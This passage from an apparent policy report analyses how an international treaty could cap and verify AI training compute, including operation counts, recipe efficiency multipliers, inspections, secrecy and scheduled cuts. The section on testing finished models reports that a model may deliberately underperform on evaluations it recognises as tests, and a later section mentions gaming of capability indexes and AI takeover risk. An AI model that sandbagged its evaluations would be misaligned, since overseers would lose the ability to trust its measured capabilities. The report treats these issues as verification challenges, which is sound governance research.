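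Two differences limit what a compute treaty can borrow from the Iran nuclear deal. First, only Iran accepted nuclear limits, in return for sanctions relief, so the parties never had to compare two rivals' machines or decide what an equal allowance would be. Second, inspectors could seal better centrifuges in a storeroom, but a better training recipe is harder to contain because it can spread in a paper or a few files. Drafters could still use effective compute the way the Iran negotiators used breakout time, to calculate limits that the treaty then states as a raw count of operations, but they would have to revise those limits whenever training recipes improved.

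## Whether inspectors could verify it

Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but under a cap on effective compute they would have to check both the number of operations in a training run and the multiplier of its recipe. They have good methods for checking the operations, at least when a developer declares the run. The multiplier is much harder to check, because it depends on a secret recipe and on the performance of a model that does not exist until the run is over.

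### Counting the operations

Analysts can calculate training compute in two ways. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, recommends that developers report both results.

The first way uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. For example, 1,000 H100 chips with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second each perform 10^24 operations in 29 days at 40% utilization. The 12 days given earlier for such a run assume full speed. The second way uses the model, multiplying the number of parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens also comes to about 10^24 operations.

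The two figures rest on different evidence, and where analysts have calculated both for the same model, the figures have differed by at most a factor of two. The short formula is accurate enough. It gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and a detailed calculation that accounts for long training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. Electricity use can provide a third estimate.

A developer can calculate the model-based figure once it has chosen a model size and a dataset. The hardware figure requires an estimate of utilization, which is usually between 20% and 60%, but disclosing it reveals less, because companies guard their architectures and datasets more closely than their chip counts.

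Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two figures as evidence of a breach. That is far too loose for a treaty with a tenfold margin, because a developer could use up the whole margin without triggering an inquiry. A twofold or threefold threshold would better fit the known accuracy of the methods. Even a perfect match proves little, since a dishonest developer can invent two numbers that agree. Erben and colleagues concede this and say that direct verification would require access to the hardware.

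In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter system. Companies would log the chip-hours of every job, along with its code and datasets, and a third-party auditor would check the log. (Larsen is the critic of effective compute from an earlier section.) They don't think their basic version would withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, though this has not been tested in practice. If they are right, the operation count would be by far the most accurate number in the treaty.

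Inspectors would also need to find undeclared runs, and the choice of unit does little to help with that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,000 H100s for a month. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% of the 20.2 million to specific buildings, though its search covered only large sites.

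### What the multiplier requires

To check a multiplier, inspectors need the recipe and its data, some comparison runs, and a test of the finished model.

Inspectors would first need to check the training recipe, but developers keep changing it. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a project that stopped two pilot runs, at one trillion and three trillion tokens, and used what it learned to adjust the recipe. The main run added new question-and-answer data and changed the proportions of web text, code, mathematics, books and papers. A multiplier measured on the first pilot would have been for a recipe that was never used at full scale. So if a rival state complains that a developer isn't using the recipe it filed, the developer may have an honest explanation. The recipe is also the most damaging thing to reveal. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that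 algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

Comparison runs can't start until a recipe exists, and they reveal it to whoever carries them out. A developer whose limit came out low can say that the inspectors tuned the learning rate better for its recipe than for the reference, and a rival can say the reverse. Either might be right, because tuning changed the results so much in the LSTM experiments.

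Testing the finished model requires the least knowledge of how the developer trained it, but testers need the weights or nearly full access to them. A state could dispute which copy they tested, how much reasoning time they allowed, and whether the model performed as well as it could. Deliberate underperformance gets harder to rule out as models get better at recognizing tests, and Scher says the field lacks evaluation methods robust to this.

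### The timing problem

The table's times and raw-compute entries come from Erben and colleagues. The last column adds what an inspector could know about the multiplier at each stage.

| Stage | Raw compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 12 months before training | Upper limit from the available chips | Nothing |
| 1 to 3 months before | Rough estimate from model size and data | Architecture, but no measurements |
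| 2 to 6 weeks before | Better estimate, from scaling experiments | Results of small comparison runs |
| Up to 2 weeks before | High-confidence estimate | Extrapolation to full scale |
| End of training, typically 2 to 6 months later | Known | Measured for the first time |

Inspectors can stop a run if they find before it starts that it will use too many operations. If they find only at the end that the multiplier was twice what everyone assumed, the developer already has a model over the limit. The model clause forbids that model, but the developer may have copied the weights. The final test comes too late to prevent the model from being trained, though it can establish a breach and correct the next limit.

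Inspectors could require a pause to test the model each time the compute used has grown by a tenth, and end the run once the model matches the reference model. The overshoot would then be at most a tenth. But a half-finished model has usually had no post-training, and *No Second Run* warns that its scores can level off while the gains available from post-training are still growing. Inspectors would therefore have to post-train a copy at every pause, which would take time and money, and do it about as well as the developer eventually will.

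In the stepped test from the section on limits, the technical body itself uses the developer's recipe to train models at larger and larger budgets, so the first model over the cap would be in a building that the body controls. This is an improvement, provided that the developer's government trusts the body with the recipe and every other government trusts it with the model.

Erben and colleagues mention a proposal that companies predict a model's test results before training, so that a regulator can judge how well they understand what they are building. Under a treaty, a developer could file a sealed forecast of the finished model's score on the Annex B tests. A forecast above the reference model's score would block the run. A forecast that turned out far too low would give inspectors a reason to examine the developer's internal experiments, because a company that spends a million dollars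 on a run has usually estimated the result beforehand.

### What small runs can predict

Any limit set in advance depends on extrapolating from smaller runs, which is unreliable when efficiency gains change with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer's efficiency multiplier over the LSTM was 7.9 at an easy target loss and 29 at a harder one, and extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives 77. An inspector who measured 7.9 and assumed it held at every scale would have set a limit for 2017 almost ten times too high.

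The size of the error depends on how far below the cap the test runs stop and how much the slopes of the two recipes differ. The next table uses the paper's fitted curves to show how many times too high the limit would be if inspectors measured the multiplier in small runs and assumed it stayed constant.

| Largest test, as a share of the reference compute at the cap | Slopes differ as for the LSTM and modern transformer | Slopes differ as for the 2017 and modern transformers |
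|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1/100 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 1/10,000 | 13 | 1.5 |

Small runs are good enough for measuring ordinary improvements to a transformer. But for a change as large as the one from the LSTM to the transformer, a test at a thousandth of the scale underestimates the gain by enough to use up most of a tenfold margin, and the inspector doesn't know in advance which kind of change a new recipe contains.

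Inspectors could run tests at several scales and extend the trend. That works when the trend is a straight line. It would have failed on the change from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, where small runs pointed in the wrong direction. Small runs can also make a recipe look better than it would be at scale, which would make the limit too strict. Scher cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly.

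Recipes may also behave differently under a cap than they have in the past. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress so far has favoured large scales, but that researchers facing a long-term compute constraint might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs. Developers under a treaty would have a strong incentive to do this. Their recipes might then have multipliers that peak at or below the cap, and inspectors' tests at lower scales would be less likely to miss them. This is speculation, however, about researchers who have never worked under such a limit.

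Inspectors can't count on detecting a new recipe while it is being developed either. Scher cites research that found developers made about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Confirming that an idea works at scale takes more chips and is easier to notice.

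### Heim's objections

Lennart Heim, a researcher who has written widely on governing AI through compute, gives regulators seven reasons not to use effective compute "for now" in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024). He instead recommends plain operation counts that agencies review regularly.

Three of the problems concern the definition, and earlier sections cover them in detail. There is no agreed way to measure performance, it is unclear when in a model's life to do so, and the few studies of algorithmic efficiency disagree widely.

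Two more objections concern the purpose of regulation. Officials might mistake a number that combines compute and capability for a complete measure of risk, and skip further tests. Using such a number also commits the regulator to holding capability constant, which may be the wrong aim if society learns to cope with a given level of capability. This last objection is weaker against a treaty like MIRI's, because waiting for society to adapt is a poor plan if the danger is superintelligence.

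The remaining two are about verification and are the hardest to answer. Raw compute is simple to measure and usually known before training, whereas measuring effective compute requires analyzing performance after training, and possibly access to proprietary information. Publishing the effective figure would also expose a company's algorithmic progress, because anyone who knew the raw figure too could divide the effective figure by it to get the multiplier. In a treaty the leak would be worse, because the cap is public. Anyone who learned that a developer may use 2 × 10^23 operations under a cap of 10^24 would know that the developer's recipe is five times as good as the reference. The technical body would therefore have to keep individual limits confidential.

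Heim thought effective compute was best suited to companies' internal use, such as in their policies on when to test new models, because a company has ready access to its own models, tools and staff. An outside agency might lack both the access and the expertise. Heim wrote that, with better research, the unit could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, based on an agreed basket of benchmarks.

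Since 2024, some parts of this argument have become stronger and others weaker. The basket now exists in the form of capability indexes, and the AI Futures Project wants the US government to build the capacity to measure frontier models with one. Multipliers have been studied more, but estimates of yearly progress still range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold. Post-training has become a bigger problem than Heim expected. Heim estimated its benefit as equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute and doubted that it could make up for several generations of scaling. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models alone gain more than twentyfold on some tests.

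Internal use of effective compute, which Heim favoured, has also mostly ended. Anthropic tried the unit with full access to its own models and nobody to deceive, and gave it up. A treaty body would have worse access, and developers would have a motive to mislead it. This seems to be the most discouraging evidence for anyone who wants to verify effective compute. However, Anthropic had no frozen reference recipe and was trying to predict dangerous capabilities. A treaty body measuring a multiplier would not have to make such predictions.

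Experiments on algorithmic efficiency would be cheaper under a treaty with a low cap than they are at the frontier. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, say that frontier experiments are prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could have dedicated resources for their own targeted studies. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the technical body could afford dozens of full-scale comparison runs.

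The study Heim co-authored still favors raw compute. It would use the EU's threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and it advises against tracking a fixed level of capability. In 2024 Heim wanted to count only pre-training, but the study by default counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Counting only pre-training would miss the roughly 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute that was spent on post-training. However, both documents discuss thresholds that trigger a closer look. A regulator can use that closer look to correct for a badly set threshold, but a treaty that bans training above its threshold has no such second stage.

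### Models that perform too well

Besides dual reporting, Erben and colleagues recommend an outlier test. Regulators would use the relationship between compute and performance to flag models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and then investigate them. The test requires only the finished model and the developer's declaration, so the developer wouldn't have to reveal secrets. Scher proposes a similar test for a treaty that restricts research, and says the result can only indicate that further investigation is needed.

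From outside, inspectors cannot tell hidden operations from a better training recipe. If a model performs as well as one trained with the reference recipe on 10^24 FLOP, but its developer declares 10^23, the developer either has a recipe that is ten times as efficient or has left out nine-tenths of the operations.

Honest developers' recipes also differ so much in efficiency that the test would miss most cheating. Suppose efficiency follows a lognormal distribution with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, and regulators flag the most efficient 5% of honest models. A developer with a typical recipe would then have to understate its compute about elevenfold before the test flagged it, so the test couldn't protect a tenfold margin. Information about the recipe would improve the test, but it would also bring back the problem of secrecy.

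A cap on effective compute makes one part of verification easier, because inspectors can call a model illegal without finding out why it outperforms the reference model.

Consistent under-reporting would gain a developer nothing if inspectors calculated its multiplier from its past models. A developer with a true multiplier of 5 has a true limit of 2 × 10^23 operations. If it always reported half of what it used, inspectors would calculate a multiplier of 10 and allow it 10^23. It would report 10^23, use 2 × 10^23, and end up exactly at its true limit. The errors would no longer cancel if the technical body measured the multiplier in its own facility. The developer would then get the correct limit and could use twice that many operations by under-reporting, so measuring the multiplier more carefully also requires counting operations more carefully.

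### Keeping the recipe secret

If no developer will show its recipe to a rival's inspectors, none of these checks gets far. Researchers have proposed several ways around this.

The most direct way to verify effective compute is to do the comparison runs in a neutral facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) calls for "trusted clusters", small groups of chips that both sides can physically secure, and lists them among the things someone still has to build. Money is not the obstacle, since 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million at the price MIRI gives for sixteen.

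Physical security protects a model's weights much better than it protects the recipe for training them. Suppose a sealed facility leaks 1,000 bits a second through an undetected channel. The weights of a 90-billion-parameter model, at one byte each, would take 23 years to leak, while a 100-kilobyte file of training code and settings would take 13 minutes. An inspector who has read the file could also remember its best idea and take it out that way. The people inside the facility should therefore see as little of the recipe as possible and leave the comparison to software that both sides have approved.

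Sealed disclosure exposes less. Before a run, the developer gives the technical body a digital fingerprint of its code and data, a short string that changes if anyone alters the files but does not reveal their contents. The body asks for the files only if a dispute arises. Scher describes a related idea, a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code for later audit. A fingerprint stops a developer from later passing off different files as the originals, but inspectors learn nothing about the multiplier until someone opens the files.

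Inspectors could also check that a declared run used the declared recipe by repeating parts of it. If a run is divided into 1,000 segments and the developer has altered 5% of them, repeating 60 chosen at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. This takes 6% of the original run's compute. Baker and colleagues want more work on detecting code and data designed to fool such checks. A successful check would confirm only which recipe the developer used, so inspectors would still need comparison runs to learn how good it is.

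Confidential computing could protect the final test. It uses a chip's security features to run a program without letting the chip's owner see or change the computation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests running evaluations this way, with only mutually approved code, and notes that a verifier might require proof that the weights under test are the ones from training or deployment. Such proof would settle disputes over which copy the testers had. Some versions of confidential computing are already common in AI chips, but Baker and colleagues say that using them for verification poses unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as reliance on suppliers that one side doesn't trust.

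| Remedy | What already exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral facility | Comparison runs on published recipes | A cluster that rival states both trust with secret ones |
| Sealed disclosure | Digital fingerprints and signatures | Their use between states for training recipes |
| Repeating parts of a run | The basic method | A version that withstands deliberate deception |
| Confidential computing | Security features in some chips | Protection good enough for rival governments |
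| Automated code review | Commercial tools that look for bugs | A reviewer that both sides trust to detect new methods |

The last row, also suggested by Scher, is an AI system that would read a developer's training code and report only findings relevant to the treaty, without showing the code to human inspectors. Under an effective cap, it could report that a recipe had changed since it was last measured, which is easier than determining how much the change is worth. Scher says it would be difficult to prove that the review happens every time and to make sure that nobody can manipulate the system.

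AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends relying on human auditors rather than cryptography to monitor the other country's laboratories comprehensively. It notes that companies already log their experiments and computing jobs. Auditors with that much access could probably check a multiplier fairly well by reading the company's own scaling experiments. But they would also learn almost everything the company knows about training models, which would be hard for a state that believes it is ahead to accept.

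Most treaty proposals do not yet address this question. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include rerunning declared workloads. No category in their comparison covers measuring how efficient a training recipe is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers verification of many agreements likely feasible, even if states need it very soon, but lists algorithmic progress as a core difficulty.

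Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three rely on hardware, and it will probably remain possible to circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start on these with little preparation, and they are better suited to verifying the multiplier than most technical checks are. Inspectors can use chips and power meters to find out how many operations a run used, but a developer's researchers usually have a good idea of how much better this year's training recipe is than last year's, and some might be willing to tell an inspector.

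## Other ways to adjust a cap for better algorithms

Heim advised regulators to count plain operations and review the limit regularly, which avoids measuring anyone's multiplier. Drafters can also avoid that measurement by writing future cuts into the treaty, forbidding new recipes, or limiting something other than the size of a training run.

### A cap that falls on a schedule

A treaty could set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and divide it by three every year. Inspectors would then only have to count operations, and every government would know the limit for any future date. The calculation is the same as for converting an effective cap into operations, except that every developer gets the same multiplier, 3^t after t years, however good its recipe is.

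If the cap falls threefold a year, a tenfold margin stays at ten when training recipes also improve threefold a year. If they improve sixfold a year, the margin halves every year and is down to 1.25 after three years. If they improve more slowly than the cap falls, the margin grows and the treaty needlessly forbids a lot of training.

With threefold cuts and sixfold improvement, the whole margin lasts 3.3 years, compared with 1.3 years if the cap never changes. A schedule of cuts is therefore worth having even if it is much too slow.

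A schedule can't adjust to unexpected progress. The transformer's median gain of 7.2 equals 1.8 years of threefold annual cuts, and a gain that large could arrive in a single month. The parties could choose a faster rate to allow for this, but then one number would again combine a guess about progress with a preference for caution.

Writing the cuts into the treaty has a political advantage because it makes them the default. In MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can block any cut that lasts longer than thirty days. If the treaty already included the cuts and stopping them took consensus, either country could use its veto to keep them in place and protect the safety margin.

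After a few years, though, the cap becomes very hard to enforce, and a cap on effective compute has the same problem. After three annual cuts, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100 chips, could reach the cap in 27 days. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink threefold a year. That means about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Eventually consumer computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.

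### A cap that a technical body reviews

The EU's AI Act provides for updates to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Erben, Heim and colleagues compare three ways to make them.

A dynamic threshold would follow the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. It would update without a new decision each time, but companies can't plan around a number that moves with their rivals' projects, and a leading laboratory could shift it by choosing what to disclose. It also wouldn't account for efficiency gains, since it follows only the size of runs.

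Regular reviews would bring in industry and technical experts at fixed intervals, but companies could time their projects and disclosures around the dates, and the field may change too much between reviews. A permanent expert body could act at any time and would build up its own expertise, but it costs more and its decisions could catch companies unprepared. The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its detailed chapter leans towards the permanent body. A treaty could have both, with the body preparing each review and calling an extra one after a breakthrough.

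Erben and colleagues expect compute thresholds to move mostly upward. They want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP immediately, because officials could not assess all the models above 10^25, and to keep raising it as training budgets grow. Raising the threshold makes sense for a rule that selects the most advanced models for scrutiny, but a treaty that bans training above a danger level needs reviews that lower its cap.

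The dynamic threshold would not work as a ban. No legal run can exceed the cap, so if only new runs count, a cap set at a tenth of the largest run would fall tenfold at every update. If runs from before the treaty also count, the largest run stays the same and so does the cap.

Regular reviews would work better. If recipes improve sixfold a year, they improve by a factor of 2.4 in six months, so with reviews every six months a tenfold margin would shrink to about fourfold before each correction. With yearly reviews, it would shrink to 1.7-fold.

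The technical body could use effective compute to prepare its advice, measuring the multiplier of the best recipe it could find and setting the cap accordingly. The treaty would contain only the resulting number of operations, much as the Iran nuclear deal limited centrifuges and left out breakout time. An error in the multiplier would then make the cap too high or too low, but it would not lead to a false accusation against a particular state. MIRI's draft already gives the body some evidence by letting it obtain and evaluate models from training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

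This approach puts states with worse recipes at a disadvantage because the same cap applies to everyone. If the best recipe has a multiplier of four, the body has to set the cap at 2.5 × 10^23 operations to keep an effective limit of 10^24. A state whose recipe has a multiplier of one can then build only a model with a quarter of the permitted effective compute. The body can correct only for recipes it knows about, so a developer that hid its best recipe would keep the cap high for everyone, including itself.

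### A cap with a list of permitted recipes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather stop the multiplier from growing. Under its draft treaty, the technical body keeps a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. MIRI explains in its post on the thresholds that the list would probably consist of methods that existed before the treaty. If this worked perfectly, the best legal training recipe would not improve after signing, so a cap on raw operations would also cap effective compute.

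Enforcing the list requires extensive inspection. Before a training run, a state must give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data, with an estimate of the number of operations it will use. Inspectors from both the United States and China then go to the training facility, check the code against the list and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse. Inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body can request copies of the model during training and pause the run if it sees worrying capabilities.

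Inspectors would only have to check whether each technique is on the list, which is easier than measuring how much it adds to effective compute because it takes no benchmark or comparison runs. But they would have to read the whole training recipe, and some of them would work for a rival government. A developer with a secret technique from before the treaty would have to either reveal it to get it approved or stop using it.

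A list of techniques also lets the multiplier grow. The change from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute raised the multiplier by a factor of 18 at 10^24 FLOP. It introduced no new architecture, optimizer or data, so an inspector looking for unfamiliar techniques could easily have allowed it. The draft covers methods for selecting and generating data, but a developer could use approved methods to build a better dataset, and data accounted for most of the progress Patel and Han measured. Listing complete recipes, with their datasets and scaling rules, would address both problems. It would not cover prompting and other methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, which the draft's definition excludes.

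Inspectors do not check training runs below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI admits that this is a gamble, in addition to the one behind its 10^24 FLOP cap, because illegal research could make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence.

The draft therefore bans the research too, including work that would greatly reduce the compute needed for powerful general-purpose AI. Enforcement would depend on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to machine intelligence.

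### Whether a cap would slow research by itself

A ban on research would be unnecessary if the cap stopped algorithms from improving. Peter Barnett of MIRI tested whether a cap would do so in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett collected 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, read the paper that introduced each one, and added up the operations used in all its experiments. The study also recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

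The experiments in the original transformer paper took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips that are now obsolete, so under MIRI's draft nobody would have had to report them. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and needed no full training run to test. Barnett also found that limiting researchers' total operations to GPT-2's training compute, or their hardware to the speed of eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

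Both of those limits are much stricter than a cap of 10^24 FLOP on each run. The total-operations limit covers every operation a researcher runs in a given period, including those in failed experiments.

The study could understate or overstate how much compute innovations need. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work that showed an idea still helped in large models. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The study also counts all innovations equally, although the half that survive a cap, which includes the transformer, could account for most of the gains or for few of them. Barnett found that the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation that needs a significant amount of compute will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at that level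 might slow progress. Barnett concludes that caps need support from other measures, such as legal restrictions.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If most efficiency gains appear only at large scale, limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers would lose those gains and would also find it harder to notice good ideas, because a technique that helps at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, or might even make a small model worse.

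These two arguments are partly about different things. Barnett considers how much compute it takes to invent a technique, while Gundlach's team measures the scale at which the technique helps. Sanderson and colleagues make the same distinction and say that researchers may often first find scale-dependent advances in small experiments. The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent and became much more valuable as training runs grew.

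For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Barnett's conclusion seems closer to the truth. Gundlach's team attributes 88% of the progress it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two scale-dependent changes, but it calculates that share for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's cap permits runs almost eighty times as large, so it would have prevented none of those gains. It would only prevent the additional gains from training runs larger than the cap.

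There is also some evidence of fast progress at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. Some of that may come from using chips more efficiently, which saves time without saving operations. The same paper describes an extreme case in which a cap would limit capability however much algorithms improved. If capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms, then better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. With T capped, capability cannot exceed T squared. The paper expresses doubt that real algorithms would stay this dependent on scale under a lasting cap.

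### Limits on capability and on research compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed rules for how companies divide their compute, rather than a cap on individual training runs. It wrote the rules for American companies, but would recommend broadly similar ones for an international agreement. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. They could use the remaining 5% to develop more capable models. To stop companies from passing off other work as safety research, the rules would require them to publish most of its code and results. A company that used the safety share to improve its own models would therefore pay for work that also helped its rivals.

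A wrong reading of the capability index would do less damage here than in a treaty that used the index to decide whether a model was legal, because officials could correct the shares at the next adjustment. Companies would still have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models and having AI systems review the companies' research. Scher is less optimistic about current methods.

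Another of its options would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. A date is much harder to dispute than a benchmark score. Auditors would need to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, but they would not need to measure how good the model is. A variant would replace the age limit with a maximum score on the index.

A treaty could also ban any model that scores above a certain level, as the last sentence of the model clause does, but this rule alone would take effect only after a model was trained.

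In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a narrower rule that would limit the share of compute a company uses to make its models more capable. In their example, this share falls from about two-thirds to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think this limit would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

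Companies would publish their figures, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects they had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The classification is the weak point. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work, and that a company could shift work into the wrong category without anyone lying.

A ceiling on research compute slows progress but doesn't limit how far it goes. A company with 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilization performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. With 15% of that, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two days or one of almost 2 × 10^26 in a year. The ceiling would make large experiments scarcer but would hardly restrict small ones. The experiments in the transformer paper used about as many operations as this company performs in one second. The ceiling also allows more research compute as companies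 buy chips. If a company's research share is cut from 64% to 15% but its total compute grows fourfold a year, it will have as much research compute as before in about a year.

Other versions would apply limits only when they become necessary. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and encouraging companies to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines changing limits on research compute with a tax on deploying models above a given capability. A tax on deployment would not stop a developer from training such a model and using it internally.

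### How the options compare

The table shows how far each option keeps the qualities that lead Erben and colleagues to favour raw training compute, and whether it lets developers keep their recipes secret. The scores are judgements made on the assumption that inspectors can count operations and find undeclared runs.

Effective compute gets a "yes" for tracking capability, but only on the agreed tests. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the concept but warns that a single number doesn't show how gains depend on scale or distinguish catching up to the frontier from advancing it. Scheduled cuts score well on gaming because developers can't do anything to change the schedule. The permitted list gets only a "partly" for capability because it depends on the research ban.

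| Method | Known before training | Checkable from outside | Tracks capability | Protects secrets | Resists gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Raw cap with scheduled cuts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Raw cap with regular reviews | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Raw cap with permitted recipes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
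| Limit on measured capability | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Limit on the share of research compute | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
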